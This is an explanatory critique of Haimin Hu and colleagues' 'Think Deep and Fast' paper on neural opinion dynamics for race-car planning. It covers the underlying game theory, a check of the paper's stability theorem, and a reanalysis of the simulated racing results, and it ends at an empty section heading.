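# "Think Deep and Fast": Haimin Hu's neural opinion dynamics for split-second human-robot interaction

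## Why robots hesitate, and how a model of opinions can break a deadlock

*Think Deep and Fast* (2024) is a robotics paper about quick decisions in close encounters between moving agents, tested on car racing. Haimin Hu wrote it with Jaime Fernández Fisac and Naomi Leonard, his colleagues at Princeton University, and with Deepak Gopinath, Jonathan DeCastro and Guy Rosman of the Toyota Research Institute, where Hu did the work as an intern. The first version appeared online in June 2024, and Hu, Fisac and colleagues (2025) presented the final version at the IEEE International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA) in May 2025. *Think Deep and Fast* claims that a neural network can learn from recorded races how to control a mathematical model of opinion formation, and that a planner using priorities from this model commits quickly to one course instead of wavering. In simulated races,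 a car with this planner overtook more often than cars using two other learned methods, and was at least as safe.

A race car is closing on a slower rival before a corner and has room to pass on either the inside or the outside. Its planning software recomputes the plan several times a second and rates the two passes almost equally, so small movements by the rival can switch the plan from one side to the other and back. The car edges left, then right, and uses up the stretch of track where both passes were possible. In a race simulated by Hu and colleagues, the planned path of the ego car (the one under the method's control) flips between the inside and the outside of the corner until the car hits its rival.

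The paper's real-life example, the collision between Max Verstappen and Lewis Hamilton at the 2021 Italian Grand Prix, is less convincing. The caption calls the collision fatal, but both drivers were unharmed, according to Formula 1's *‘Tactical foul’ or ‘racing incident’?* (2021). It also attributes the crash to Verstappen's failure to decide in time to slow down or take the escape route. The stewards did find him predominantly to blame, but Toto Wolff, the head of Hamilton's team, called the move a tactical foul, which would mean that Verstappen had made a decision, though a bad one.

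### The race as a game

A rival reacts to what the robot does, but a planner that predicts the rival's path and then steers around it ignores this. Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues (2019) point out in *Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games* that such a planner can't find manoeuvres that depend on how others respond, and that its safety may rest on a false prediction, such as that a pedestrian will step aside.

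A dynamic game keeps the mutual dependence in. It is a model in which several agents act over time, each minimising its own cost, while their actions jointly move a shared physical state. In discrete time steps,

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t), \qquad J^i = \sum_{k=0}^{T} c^i_k(x_k, u_k; \theta^i).$$

Here x is the state (the positions, headings and speeds of both cars), u collects everyone's steering and acceleration, and c is what agent i pays at each step. The parameters θ are weights on the parts of that cost: how much a lost tenth of a second matters, for instance, against running close to the edge of the track. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies π* from which no agent gains by departing alone. For every agent i and every other strategy it might adopt,

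$$J^i(\pi^{i*}, \pi^{-i*}) \le J^i(\pi^{i}, \pi^{-i*}),$$

where −i stands for all the other agents.

Exact equilibria are impractical to compute for most games of this kind. In the general equations, each agent's optimum depends on everyone else's, and the time and memory needed to solve the equations grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Two cars with four variables each have eight in total, so a grid with 50 values per variable has about 39 trillion points. The planner in the paper has a tenth of a second to compute each plan.

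So the planner approximates a solution with the algorithm of Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, which uses the fact that games with linear motion and quadratic costs can be solved efficiently. The algorithm starts from a guess at everybody's strategy and simulates the resulting trajectory. Around that trajectory, it replaces the true motion with a linear approximation and the true costs with quadratic ones, and solves the simpler game. Then it moves the strategies a small step towards that solution and repeats the process until the trajectory stops changing. The step has to be small because a full step often lands so far from the old trajectory that the approximations no longer hold, and the procedure diverges. On a 2017 laptop, this took under a quarter of a second for two cars and a pedestrian at an intersection, and under 50 milliseconds each time a real robot replanned while crossing a room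 with two people in it.

There is no proof that the procedure converges. When it does, it reaches an equilibrium of the approximate game, which may not be even a local equilibrium of the true one. Its dependence on the starting guess matters more for the problem of hesitation. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues simulated three people swapping places in a hallway too narrow for all of them to pass at once, and ran the algorithm from 500 random starting strategies. Nearly all the runs fell into one of three patterns, which differed in who made room for whom. All three are plausible, and the algorithm has no rule for choosing among them. Hu, Nakamura and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Coordination through Game-Induced Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics*, say this kind of ambiguity can cause deadlock, which roboticists sometimes call the "freezing robot" problem.

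### Reading costs off behaviour

All of this presupposes the weights θ. The ego car doesn't know its rival's, and its own are hard to write down by hand. An inverse dynamic game is the problem of recovering the agents' costs from recordings of how they behaved. In the form that Hu and colleagues use, it is a maximum-likelihood problem:

$$\max_{\theta} \; \max_{(x,\,u)\, \in\, \Gamma(\theta)} \; p(y \mid x, u).$$

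Here y is the recording, x and u now stand for whole trajectories of states and controls, and Γ(θ) is the set of equilibrium trajectories that the weights θ would produce. The task is to find weights whose equilibrium makes the recording most probable. A solver repeatedly solves the game for the current θ, compares the result with the recording, calculates how a small change in θ would improve the match, and adjusts θ.

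The recording can be quite poor. In *Cost Inference for Feedback Dynamic Games from Noisy Partial State Observations*, Li, Chiu and colleagues (2023) consider a highway problem in which one car tries to guide another into a lane. The observer must infer four weights from noisy positions, with no speeds and no data for nine of the forty time steps. They also show that quite different costs can explain the same drive equally well. Maximum likelihood does not reveal this ambiguity. *Inferring Foresightedness in Dynamic Noncooperative Games* (2024) notes that it yields only point estimates, and that other research infers whole probability distributions over the weights instead.

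Hu and colleagues object that these methods mostly fit one fixed set of weights to one trajectory. A driver may sit behind a rival through a fast bend and then try to pass under braking, and no single weight on overtaking describes both stretches. *Online and Offline Learning of Player Objectives from Partial Observations* (Peters, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that lets a robot refit the costs during the encounter. But each refit requires solving the inverse game again while the cars are moving, and it can detect a change of intent only after that change shows in the driving.

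The complaint is somewhat overstated. Li and colleagues note that their formulation extends to several trajectories, and the cost functions they learned predicted behaviour from starting points outside the data. In *Learning to Play Trajectory Games Against Opponents with Unknown Objectives* (2022), Liu, Peters and Alonso-Mora had also briefly tried a neural network that predicts the objectives. These methods lack an account of how a preference forms and hardens over a second or two.

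### An opinion that runs away from zero

That account comes from a model of group decisions. In classical models of opinion formation, each agent moves towards a weighted average of everyone's opinions. Oddly, this means that agents influence each other more strongly the further apart their opinions are. Averaging also cannot break a deadlock, since the average of several neutral opinions is neutral. *Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics with Tunable Sensitivity* (Bizyaeva, Franci and Leonard, 2020) makes one change, which is to let the influence of an opinion level off as the opinion grows. The resulting equations are called nonlinear opinion dynamics, or NOD.

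One agent with one option is enough to see the effect. Let the opinion state z be a number that is positive if the agent favours passing on the outside, negative if it disfavours it, and zero if it is neutral. The opinion changes according to

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = -d\,z + b + \lambda \tanh(\alpha z).$$

Damping, d, pulls the opinion back to zero. The bias, b, is a constant push from outside evidence or habit. The last term feeds the opinion back into itself. Because tanh is nearly a straight line close to zero and flattens at 1 and −1, the feedback grows with the opinion while the opinion is small, then levels off. Attention, λ, scales that feedback. In the example that follows, d = α = 1, b = 0.01, which is a trace of evidence for the outside, and the opinion starts at z = 0.

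At λ = 0.5, damping dominates. Near z = 0, the equation is roughly dz/dt = −0.5z + 0.01, so the opinion rises slowly to about 0.02 and stays there, leaving the car effectively undecided.

At λ = 2 the sign in front of z flips, and the equation near zero becomes dz/dt = z + 0.01. The further the opinion gets from zero, the faster it moves away. It grows exponentially, reaching about 0.02 after one unit of time, 0.06 after two and 0.19 after three. Then tanh flattens and the opinion settles near 1.9, almost a hundred times as strong as before with the same evidence.

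The switch happens at λ = d/α, which is 1 here. Without the bias, zero is the only resting point below this threshold, and the opinion returns to it after any disturbance. Above the threshold, zero is still a resting point, but even the slightest disturbance grows, and there are two stable committed states, one on each side of zero (near 1.9 and −1.9 when λ = 2). A qualitative change like this, as a parameter passes a critical value, is called a bifurcation. This one is a pitchfork bifurcation, named for its graph, in which one line splits into three.

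Near the threshold, tiny inputs have large effects. With λ at exactly 1, a bias of 0.01 produces an opinion of about 0.31, and a bias ten times smaller still produces 0.14. This sensitivity lets the model break a tie between two equally good passes, but it also calls for care. With a bias of −0.01 instead, the opinion at λ = 2 moves to the opposite side just as fast. The equation guarantees a choice, but it has no term for whether the gap on the chosen side is open.

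Once the opinion has formed, it holds. At λ = 2 the bias would have to drop below about −0.53 to dislodge an opinion that a bias of 0.01 had set in motion. Bizyaeva and colleagues count this memory, or hysteresis, as protection against noise, and for a car that would otherwise dither it is. For a car whose gap has just closed it is a liability. (A later variant, *Spiking Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics (S-NOD) for Agile Decision-Making* (2024), works with short spikes of opinion rather than lasting commitments.)

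Commitment can also be slow. The growth rate near zero is λα − d, so at λ = 1.05 the opinion leaves neutral at a twentieth of the rate it has at λ = 2. In their review of the field, *Fast and Flexible Multiagent Decision-Making*, Leonard, Bizyaeva and Franci (2024) warn that if attention does not depend on the opinion and only rises slowly past the threshold, the decision is slow too. They remedy this by making attention rise with the strength of the opinion, so that each increases the other.

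### The full model, and its open dials

With several agents and several options, agent i has an opinion about each option ℓ, and the equation in Hu and colleagues' paper becomes

$$\dot z^i_\ell = -d^i_\ell z^i_\ell + b^i_\ell + \lambda\Big[ S_1\Big(\alpha^i_\ell z^i_\ell + \sum_{j\neq i}\gamma^{ij}_\ell z^j_\ell\Big) + \sum_{p\neq \ell} S_2\Big(\beta^i_{\ell p} z^i_p + \sum_{j\neq i}\delta^{ij}_{\ell p} z^j_p\Big)\Big].$$

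S₁ and S₂ are functions that level off, such as tanh. (The paper also requires their second derivative at zero to be nonzero, which rules out tanh. Leonard and colleagues drop that condition, so this looks like a harmless slip.) Damping and bias work as before, but now separately for each agent and option. Attention is a single number, shared by all agents, that sets how strongly every opinion acts on itself and on the others. Self-reinforcement, α, is the loop from the one-agent example.

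The other gains determine how one opinion influences another. The gain γ sets how the rival's opinion of an option affects the ego car's opinion of the same option. If γ is negative, a rival that leans to the inside makes the inside less attractive to the ego car. The gain δ links the rival's opinion of one option to the ego car's opinion of a different option, so the same lean can make the outside more attractive. The gain β links opinions within one agent, so a growing preference for overtaking can strengthen its preference for the outside line. Hu and colleagues keep β at zero or above, but Bizyaeva and colleagues also allow negative values, which make a preference for one option weaken the agent's preference for the others.

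Coupling passes opinions between agents and also lowers the threshold for commitment. Leonard and colleagues work out the case of two agents and two opposed options. With a link of strength 1 in both directions, the critical attention falls from d/α to d/(α + 1), or from 1 to 0.5 with the numbers above. At λ = 0.75, a lone car would stay neutral, while two coupled cars would commit. A positive link leads both cars to the same side. Two cars in one corner need a negative link, which sends them to opposite sides.

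But the model has many parameters to set. The racing example in the paper has seven opinions, four for the ego car and three for the rival. It needs 21 parameters for damping, bias and self-reinforcement, 18 for the links within each agent and one for attention, which makes 40 before counting any coupling between the cars. In a corridor-passing experiment that Hu and colleagues cite, the researchers designed the model by hand. Hu, Nakamura and colleagues had derived some of the couplings from solved games, but only for mutually exclusive options. Fixed values would not work in a race anyway, because the right values change as the cars move. A bias towards the outside is right while the outside is open but may be wrong half a second later. High attention helps at the braking point, but on an empty straight it only turns noise into a strong opinion. Hu and colleagues therefore set out to learn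 from data how the parameters should depend on the physical state.

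## How the method learns to commit, and what its guarantee proves

An opinion about the outside line does nothing until it affects the driving. Hu and colleagues make this connection by using each opinion state as the weight on one term of the agent's cost. At time step t, agent i pays

$$c^i_t(x_t,u_t;z^i_t)=\bar c^i_t(x_t,u_t)+\sum_{\ell} z^i_{\ell,t}\;c^i_{\ell,t}(x_t,u_t).$$

Each basis cost $c_\ell$ is zero or positive and belongs to one option. The residual cost, $\bar c$, contains everything that doesn't depend on the options. A game with costs of this form is an opinion-guided dynamic game.

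In the racing example, the ego car's four opinions are about overtaking the rival, following it, moving to the inside and moving to the outside. The rival's three are about blocking the ego car, moving to the inside and moving to the outside. The residual cost includes lap time, safety and control effort.

A positive opinion of an option penalises the planner for neglecting it, and the penalty grows with the opinion. A negative opinion turns the penalty into a reward for staying away from the option. When the opinion is zero, the term drops out, so a car with neutral opinions optimises only lap time, safety and control effort. The model that Hu, Nakamura and colleagues built in 2023 instead converted opinions into probabilities, and a neutral car gave every option the same probability.

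### Two networks and a memory

The opinions themselves come from three equations:

$$z_0=h_{z_0}(x_0;\phi_0),\qquad \eta_t=h_\eta(x_t;\phi),\qquad z_{t+1}=g(z_t;\eta_t).$$

The network $h_{z_0}$ runs once, at the start of an encounter, and turns the cars' physical state into starting opinions, so the car doesn't have to start neutral when the situation already favours one option. The network $h_\eta$ runs at every time step and outputs η, which contains all the NOD parameters for every agent. The function g is the NOD equation in discrete time, and φ and φ₀ are the numbers that training adjusts inside the two networks.

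In Neural NOD, the combined model, the next opinion depends on the current opinion as well as the physical state. If the rival car twitches left and back, the movement affects how the opinion changes, but an opinion that is already strong will usually persist. A simpler design would use a network to map the physical state directly to the cost weights. Those weights would depend only on the cars' current state, so the same twitch could make them shift and then shift back.

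The current state may leave out useful information, such as whether the rival has been drifting towards the inside for the past second. Hu and colleagues note that $h_\eta$ could be a network that takes a history of states as input. Their racing version uses the current state and a plain feed-forward network with five hidden layers of 256 units each.

### Training through the game solver

Nobody can record a driver's opinion of the outside line. The data contain only motion, so training can't compare the model's opinions with correct ones and has to judge them by the driving that they produce. The training problem is

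$$\max_{\phi,\,\phi_0,\,\{(x_n,u_n)\}}\;\sum_{n=1}^{N}p(y_n\mid x_n,u_n)\quad\text{subject to}\quad (x_n,u_n)\in\Gamma(\phi,\phi_0)\ \text{for every } n.$$

This is an inverse dynamic game with two changes. There are now N recordings $y_n$ in place of one, and the unknowns are the networks' parameters in place of a fixed set of cost weights. The result is a rule that produces weights for any state, including states that appear in none of the recordings. (The formula adds up likelihoods, whereas the usual objective for independent recordings adds up their logarithms. For the racing model, Hu and colleagues did use a negative log-likelihood.)

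For one recorded race, a round of training goes like this. The networks and the NOD equation generate opinions, which become cost weights. A game solver computes the equilibrium trajectories for those weights, and the likelihood measures how well they match the recording. The program then works backwards through the same chain to find out how a small change in each network parameter would improve the match. In outline,

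$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \phi}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial (x,u)}\cdot\frac{\partial (x,u)}{\partial z}\cdot\frac{\partial z}{\partial \eta}\cdot\frac{\partial \eta}{\partial \phi},$$

where L is the training objective.

The difficult factor is $\partial(x,u)/\partial z$, which measures how an equilibrium shifts when a cost weight changes. Changing the ego car's weight on overtaking changes how it drives, which changes the rival's best response, which changes how the ego car drives again. The racing model uses Li and colleagues' method, which approximates the gradient because the exact one is hard to compute in nonlinear games.

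Their method assumes a feedback Nash equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is a rule that maps the current state to an action, and the rules must remain in equilibrium from any later state. In an open-loop equilibrium, each agent instead fixes its whole sequence of actions at the start. Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with a game in which one player tries to drive a second to a target point while the second tries to catch the first. The two kinds of equilibrium lead to clearly different paths, even with the same cost functions. Racing drivers respond to where the other car goes, so the feedback version seems to fit racing better.

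Quite different cost functions can explain the same drive, so two training runs could end with different opinions that reproduce the recordings equally well. A learned opinion is therefore not a measurement of what the driver wanted.

All of this happens before the race, so the car doesn't have to solve an inverse game on the track, as long as the encounter is similar enough to the training data for the networks to generalise.

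### One tenth of a second on the track

Suppose that the ego car's opinion of the outside is 0.2 as it approaches the braking point. (The numbers in this example are made up, and it ignores the links between opinions.)

The positions, headings and speeds of both cars go into $h_\eta$, which returns a damping of 1, a bias of 0.5, a self-reinforcement of 2 and an attention of 8. The NOD equation then gives

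$$\frac{dz}{dt}=-0.2+0.5+8\tanh(0.4)\approx 3.34,$$

so over one planning step, a tenth of a second, the opinion rises by about 0.33, to 0.53. This number becomes the weight on the cost term for the outside line. With the new weights in place, the iterative solver of Fridovich-Keil and colleagues computes an approximate equilibrium for both cars. The ego car carries out the first steering and acceleration commands, and the cycle starts again. If the parameters stayed the same, the opinion would reach 1.16 after the second step and 1.88 after the third. The preference would have grown more than ninefold in three tenths of a second.

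The solver also predicts the rival's path from the rival's three opinions. The weights are indexed by time and can change along the plan, so the ego car can anticipate that a rival will start blocking in half a second.

A rival may be slow to decide, though, and a model with fast commitment built in would then predict it badly. Hu and colleagues therefore suggest a mixed version that keeps the NOD equation for the ego car and uses a general neural network to compute the rival's next opinions from the current opinions and the physical state. This would probably improve the predictions, but the paper's theorem would no longer apply, because it assumes that every agent's opinions follow the NOD equation.

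### The guarantee against indecision

The theorem applies near z = 0, the point where every agent is neutral. Near this point, a matrix J₀ describes how each opinion affects itself and the others, before attention scales these effects. Its diagonal entries are the self-reinforcement gains, and the rest are the couplings between opinions. Each eigenvalue of J₀ corresponds to a pattern of opinions that grows or shrinks as a unit, such as "ego outside, rival inside". If the eigenvalue's real part is positive, the interactions amplify the pattern, while damping counteracts this growth.

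Theorem 1 sets the critical attention at

$$\lambda^*=\frac{\text{largest damping coefficient}}{\text{largest positive real part among the eigenvalues of } J_0}.$$

According to the theorem, if there is no bias and λ exceeds λ*, neutrality is an unstable equilibrium, and an arbitrarily small bias makes the opinions leave it at an exponential rate. For a single opinion, J₀ is α and the threshold λ* reduces to d/α.

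Hu and colleagues present the theorem as a tool for designers, who can compute λ* from the network's output and then raise the attention or the self-reinforcement until neutrality becomes unstable. In their races, they let the network set the attention. Nothing in the training objective keeps the attention above λ*, so a trained model doesn't automatically meet the theorem's condition.

### Checking the proof

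The calculations from here on are original, except where the text names a source.

The proof linearises the model near neutrality and gives $\dot z=(-D+J_0)z+b$, where D is the diagonal matrix of damping coefficients. The attention λ is missing from the matrix, which should be $-D+\lambda J_0$. Without λ, attention would not affect stability and there would be no threshold. Hu, Nakamura and colleagues included the factor in the corresponding proof in 2023, so the omission is probably a misprint.

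Lemma 1 has a more serious flaw. It is meant to show that J₀ has an eigenvalue with a positive real part, without which λ* doesn't exist. The proof splits J₀ into a matrix of self-reinforcement gains and a matrix of couplings, then adds their eigenvalues. This is valid when the two matrices commute, for instance when all the gains are equal, but not in general.

The conclusion still holds. The couplings contribute nothing to the diagonal of J₀, so its trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) equals the sum of the self-reinforcement gains. The trace also equals the sum of the eigenvalues. If at least one gain is positive and none is negative, the trace is positive, so at least one eigenvalue must have a positive real part. If all the gains are zero, J₀ consists only of couplings, and the lemma's condition already guarantees such an eigenvalue. The lemma is therefore easier to satisfy in practice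 than it looks, because a single positive gain is enough if none is negative.

The formula for λ* is a different matter, because it can give the wrong number. Take one opinion per car, on how much that car favours the outside. The ego car wants to avoid the side that the rival defends, so the rival's opinion acts on it with a coupling of −1.5. The rival wants to cover whichever side the ego car chooses, so its coupling is +1.5. Let the ego car have damping 4 and self-reinforcement 5, and the rival damping 2 and self-reinforcement 0, with no bias. Then

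$$J_0=\begin{pmatrix}5&-1.5\\1.5&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad -D+1\cdot J_0=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1.5\\1.5&-2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of J₀ are 4.5 and 0.5. This gives λ* = 4/4.5, or about 0.89, so neutrality should be unstable at λ = 1. But the matrix on the right has a double eigenvalue of −0.5, so small opinions die away and both cars stay neutral. Neutrality becomes unstable only at λ ≈ 1.05.

Using the largest damping fails, even though it looks cautious, because the rival's damping is low. When the ego car leans to the outside, the rival follows, which pushes the ego car back towards neutral. A rival with low damping forms a stronger opinion in response, so it pushes back harder. If the rival's damping were also 4, the threshold would be exactly 0.89, but lowering it to 2 makes the ego car's indecision harder to break.

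The formula is exact when all damping coefficients are equal, as the earlier theory assumed. The 2020 theorem by Bizyaeva and colleagues and the 2023 proof by Hu, Nakamura and colleagues both use a single damping value for all agents. In *Multi-topic belief formation through bifurcations over signed social networks*, Bizyaeva, Franci and Leonard (2023) also derive their threshold for equal damping and gains. They say their bifurcation results hold for unequal parameters too, but this doesn't mean the largest damping coefficient can replace the shared one in the formula.

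With unequal damping, the formula is still safe if no coupling is negative, though it may set attention higher than necessary. It is also safe when two cars avoid each other, since reversing the sign of one car's opinion makes both couplings positive. It can fail when one car avoids and the other pursues, which roughly describes attack and defence in a race.

Sufficiently high attention always makes neutrality unstable, because λJ₀ eventually outweighs the damping. The theorem's basic idea is therefore sound, and an easy fix is to compute the eigenvalues of $-D+\lambda J_0$ directly. For seven opinions this is a seven-by-seven matrix, so the calculation takes very little computation.

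### Leaving neutral without deciding

Even with the right threshold, an unstable neutral state doesn't ensure a decision. The proof describes the change at λ* as a pitchfork bifurcation, which creates two committed states. A pitchfork requires the eigenvalue that crosses zero to be real, a condition stated explicitly in the pitchfork theorem of *Constraint-Induced Redistribution of Social Influence in Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics* (2026). Bizyaeva, Franci and Leonard proved in *Sustained oscillations in multi-topic belief dynamics over signed networks* (2022) that opinions can leave neutral and oscillate indefinitely when the leading eigenvalues are a complex pair.

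The ego car can keep wavering even while the theorem's condition holds, and two cars are enough to show this. In this example, the couplings stay at −1.5 and +1.5, but every damping and self-reinforcement value is 1. Damping is now equal, so the formula correctly gives λ* = 1. Above that value, the ego car leans to the outside, the rival moves to cover it, the ego car switches to the inside, and the rival follows again. With tanh as the levelling-off function, the equations have no resting point other than neutral, so the chase never ends. Just above the threshold, one cycle takes about 4.2 units of time.

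Hu, Nakamura and colleagues found a related problem in their 2023 model, in which self-reinforcement vanishes at neutrality. They found that couplings of opposite sign could not make neutrality unstable in that model. In the newer model, if self-reinforcement is strong enough relative to the couplings, it makes neutrality unstable and the cars commit.

Opinions can also grow without favouring either side. The original NOD model forces an agent's opinions to sum to zero, so a preference for the inside implies an equal aversion to the outside. Neural NOD drops this rule because a car should be able to favour compatible options, such as overtaking and moving to the outside, at the same time. But without the rule, a car can also favour the inside and the outside at once. If a car has only these two opinions, and damping, attention, self-reinforcement and the link between the opinions all equal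 1, the critical attention is 0.5, so the theorem applies. Near neutral, the sum of the two opinions grows exponentially while their difference shrinks at the same rate, so the car soon strongly favours both sides. If the two cost terms are squared distances from the inside and outside lines, the lowest-cost position is halfway between them, possibly right behind the rival. The theorem doesn't rule this out, though suitable biases or couplings to the rival's opinions can prevent it, and training may well find them.

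The theorem's other half says that with a bias, neutrality is no longer an equilibrium, and the paper describes the model as ultrasensitive there. The result is weaker than that word suggests, because it sets no condition on attention. The one-agent example with λ = 0.5 satisfies it, yet its opinion stalled at 0.02. Bizyaeva and colleagues distinguish such small, proportional responses from the large opinions that nonlinear feedback creates, and they locate ultrasensitivity near the critical attention.

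The analysis is also local, so it covers only small opinions, and it treats the NOD parameters as constants, although the network can change them ten times a second. A pattern of opinions that grows under one set of parameters may shrink under the next. Even with constant parameters, exponential growth may be too slow for a decision at a corner, because the theorem sets no minimum rate. At a growth rate of 1 per second, an opinion takes about 4.6 seconds to rise from 0.01 to 1. Doing so in half a second requires a rate of about 9 per second.

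The theorem describes how opinions behave and does not rule out collisions. The cars' positions enter it only through the parameters that the network derives from them. Protection against a crash has to come from the safety term in the residual cost, which the planner weighs against the opinion terms. When the opinion on overtaking rises from 1 to 2, the planner will accept a safety term twice as large for the same progress in overtaking.

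## What the racing experiments show

Theorem 1 covers only the first moments after an opinion leaves neutral, so the evidence that Neural NOD improves racing has to come from simulation. Hu and colleagues built a full-scale virtual copy of Thunderhill Raceway in Willows, California, and raced two cars on it.

Each simulated car follows a kinematic bicycle model, which treats the car as one front and one rear wheel that roll without slipping. The model leaves out tyre grip, so a car can't slide or spin, however fast it takes a corner. The planner uses the same model to predict the cars' motion, so it can predict exactly how its own car will respond to a steering command, which it couldn't do on a real track.

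Both cars must keep at least one wheel inside the track limits, but only the ego car is responsible for avoiding collisions. A crash counts against the ego car even if the rival cuts across its path.

### The competing methods

Hu and colleagues compare Neural NOD with two other methods that learn from recorded races. The closer competitor is MLP-IG ("multi-layer perceptron learned from an inverse game"), a plain neural network that maps the cars' current state directly to cost weights. It learns through the same inverse game as Neural NOD and passes these cost weights to the same kind of game solver.

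The other baseline is end-to-end behaviour cloning, which doesn't use a game. Its network learns to output the controls the demonstrator would have chosen in the current state. All the networks have the same architecture and number of parameters.

The idea for MLP-IG comes from *Learning to Play Trajectory Games Against Opponents with Unknown Objectives*, where Liu, Peters and Alonso-Mora used a two-layer network to give their solver a first guess at the other drivers' objectives. In simulated merging with seven cars, this cut computing time by more than 60% with a marginal loss in performance. The racing version is a much larger network, so it is not at a disadvantage from being too small.

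The experiments test three hypotheses. Neural NOD should drive more safely and efficiently than the two baselines, and it should cope better with rivals that behave differently from those in the training data. The inverse-game training should also work on noisy recordings of human drivers.

### Four sets of races

For three of the four conditions, the networks learned from synthetic races in which a game solver did the driving. They then raced against three kinds of rival:

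- Familiar rivals used a game planner with a random weight on blocking between 0 and 30, the same range as in the training data.
- Aggressive rivals used the same planner with a blocking weight between 60 and 80.
- The cloned rival used the behaviour-cloning policy.

For the fourth condition, Hu and colleagues trained all three methods on data from people of varying skill, who had driven the ego car in a simulator against a rival trained by reinforcement learning. In the test races, the rival was again a game planner with random weights. Every planner drove 100 races from random starting states in each condition.

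A race is safe if the ego car stays within the track limits and never hits its rival. Hu and colleagues define the overtaking rate as the share of all races in which the ego car drives safely, passes the rival and is still ahead at the end. Their figures don't fit this definition. Neural NOD's reported rate against familiar rivals is 96.84%, but a share of 100 races has to be a whole percentage. The figure does match 92 of the 95 safe races. All the other reported rates also correspond to whole numbers of races when taken as shares of the safe races. The last column of the table gives the counts calculated this way.

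| Condition (100 races per planner) | Safe races: Neural NOD / MLP-IG / cloning | Reported overtaking rate, % | Safe overtakes, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar rivals | 95 / 95 / 90 | 96.84 / 93.68 / 88.89 | 92 / 89 / 80 |
| Aggressive rivals | 91 / 82 / 66 | 76.92 / 62.20 / 60.61 | 70 / 51 / 40 |
| Cloned rival | 87 / 70 / 55 | 74.71 / 61.43 / 61.82 | 65 / 43 / 34 |
| Trained on human driving | 81 / 78 / 62 | 82.72 / 53.85 / 75.81 | 67 / 42 / 47 |

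Dividing by safe races inflates the overtaking rate of a planner that crashes often. Against the cloned rival, the reported rate puts cloning slightly ahead of MLP-IG, although MLP-IG completed 43 safe overtakes and cloning only 34. The error also understates Neural NOD's lead over MLP-IG in that condition, which is 13 percentage points by the reported rate but 22 by the count.

With training on human driving, MLP-IG overtook safely in 42 races, was unsafe in 22, and finished the other 36 safely but behind. For Neural NOD, the counts were 67, 19 and 14. The two planners were unsafe about equally often, so nearly all of Neural NOD's advantage comes from races in which MLP-IG never got past or lost the lead again. MLP-IG may have hesitated in some of these races, but a planner that stays behind because it finds no gap would produce the same result.

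### Which differences are larger than chance

With 100 races per planner, some of these gaps could be luck. A rough check is to treat the races as independent and compare each gap with its standard error. Against aggressive rivals, Neural NOD was safe in 91 races and MLP-IG in 82, and the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.91\times 0.09}{100}+\frac{0.82\times 0.18}{100}}\approx 0.048,$$

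or 4.8 races. The gap of 9 races is a little under two standard errors, which makes it borderline. If two planners were equally good, a gap of two standard errors or more would still turn up about one time in twenty.

The evidence for gains in overtaking is stronger. Neural NOD completed 19 more safe overtakes than MLP-IG against aggressive rivals, 22 more against the cloned rival and 25 more after training on human driving. Each of these gaps has a standard error of about 7. Against familiar rivals it completed 3 more, with a standard error of 4, so there is no clear difference.

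Neural NOD was clearly safer than MLP-IG only against the cloned rival, where the gap was 17 races with a standard error of 5.7. After training on human driving, its safety lead was 3 races, which could easily be chance, and against familiar rivals the two tied on safety. Hu and colleagues nevertheless write that Neural NOD beat both baselines on all metrics in both of those settings. It did have the best score on every metric after training on human driving, but not against familiar rivals.

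Neural NOD beat cloning by a wider margin, with clearly more safe overtakes in all four conditions and clearly more safe races in every condition except the one with familiar rivals.

Four of the eight comparisons with MLP-IG show a clear difference, and all four remain clear after a standard correction for making eight comparisons. The calculation may be too cautious, because the planners may have faced the same 100 starting states, in which case pairing the races would give a more precise comparison. But the calculation accounts only for chance variation between races. Retraining the same network from different random initial values could produce a better or worse driver, and the results don't measure how much performance would vary.

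The results support the hypothesis about unfamiliar rivals fairly well. When the rivals changed from familiar to aggressive, Neural NOD made 22 fewer safe overtakes, MLP-IG 38 fewer and cloning 40 fewer. The number of safe races fell by 4, 13 and 24, respectively. Aggressive rivals are also harder to pass, though, so these drops can't be attributed to unfamiliarity alone. Testing planners trained on aggressive rivals would help separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of difficulty.

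The hypothesis about human data has weaker support. Neural NOD learned something useful from the recordings, since it overtook safely in two thirds of its races. But the comparison doesn't include the human drivers' own results, so it's unclear how close its driving came to theirs.

### Distance and steering

Hu and colleagues also measured how far the ego car was ahead of its rival at the end of a race. Neural NOD had the largest average lead in every condition. They describe its advantage in distance against aggressive rivals as significant, but its average lead was 7.6 metres and MLP-IG's was 4.5, with standard deviations of about 40 metres. That 3.1-metre difference is only about half its standard error. Neural NOD's advantage over MLP-IG reaches two standard errors only against familiar rivals.

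The first version of the paper includes a fourth metric, which adds up how much the steering rate changes from one time step to the next. Hu and colleagues use it as a sign of how likely the car is to spin out, although the simulated car cannot spin. The metric is more interesting as a rough indicator of wavering, because a car that keeps switching between the inside and the outside should score high.

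Neural NOD and MLP-IG score similarly on this metric. Their averages were 1.29 and 1.32 radians per second against familiar rivals, and 1.09 and 1.07 against aggressive ones. Neural NOD steered somewhat more smoothly in the other two conditions, but the difference was at most about two standard errors. Cloning scored between 1.87 and 2.52 across the four conditions, so the metric can detect jerky driving.

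This is weak evidence against the idea that Neural NOD wins because MLP-IG wavers from side to side. But the metric is crude, because a planned path can flip without much steering if the next plan flips it back, and a car that slows down and gives up on a pass may steer very smoothly.

### An unfair advantage over cloning

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the races against game-planning rivals give Neural NOD and MLP-IG an advantage over cloning. The ego car's game solver doesn't have the rival's cost weights, but it does have the terms in the rival's cost and a model of how the cars move. The cloning network has none of this information.

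"Think Deep and Fast" includes races against the cloned rival to remove this advantage, since that rival doesn't plan with a game. Neural NOD still drove safely in 87 races, compared with 55 for cloning. This is good evidence that its lead doesn't depend on facing a rival with the same kind of planner. The test isn't perfect, because the cloned policy learned from races driven by a game solver and probably imitates some of its behavior. The fourth condition used game-planning rivals again, so the advantage over cloning returned.

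None of this affects the comparison between Neural NOD and MLP-IG, which have the same information about the rival.

### Two passes and a full lap

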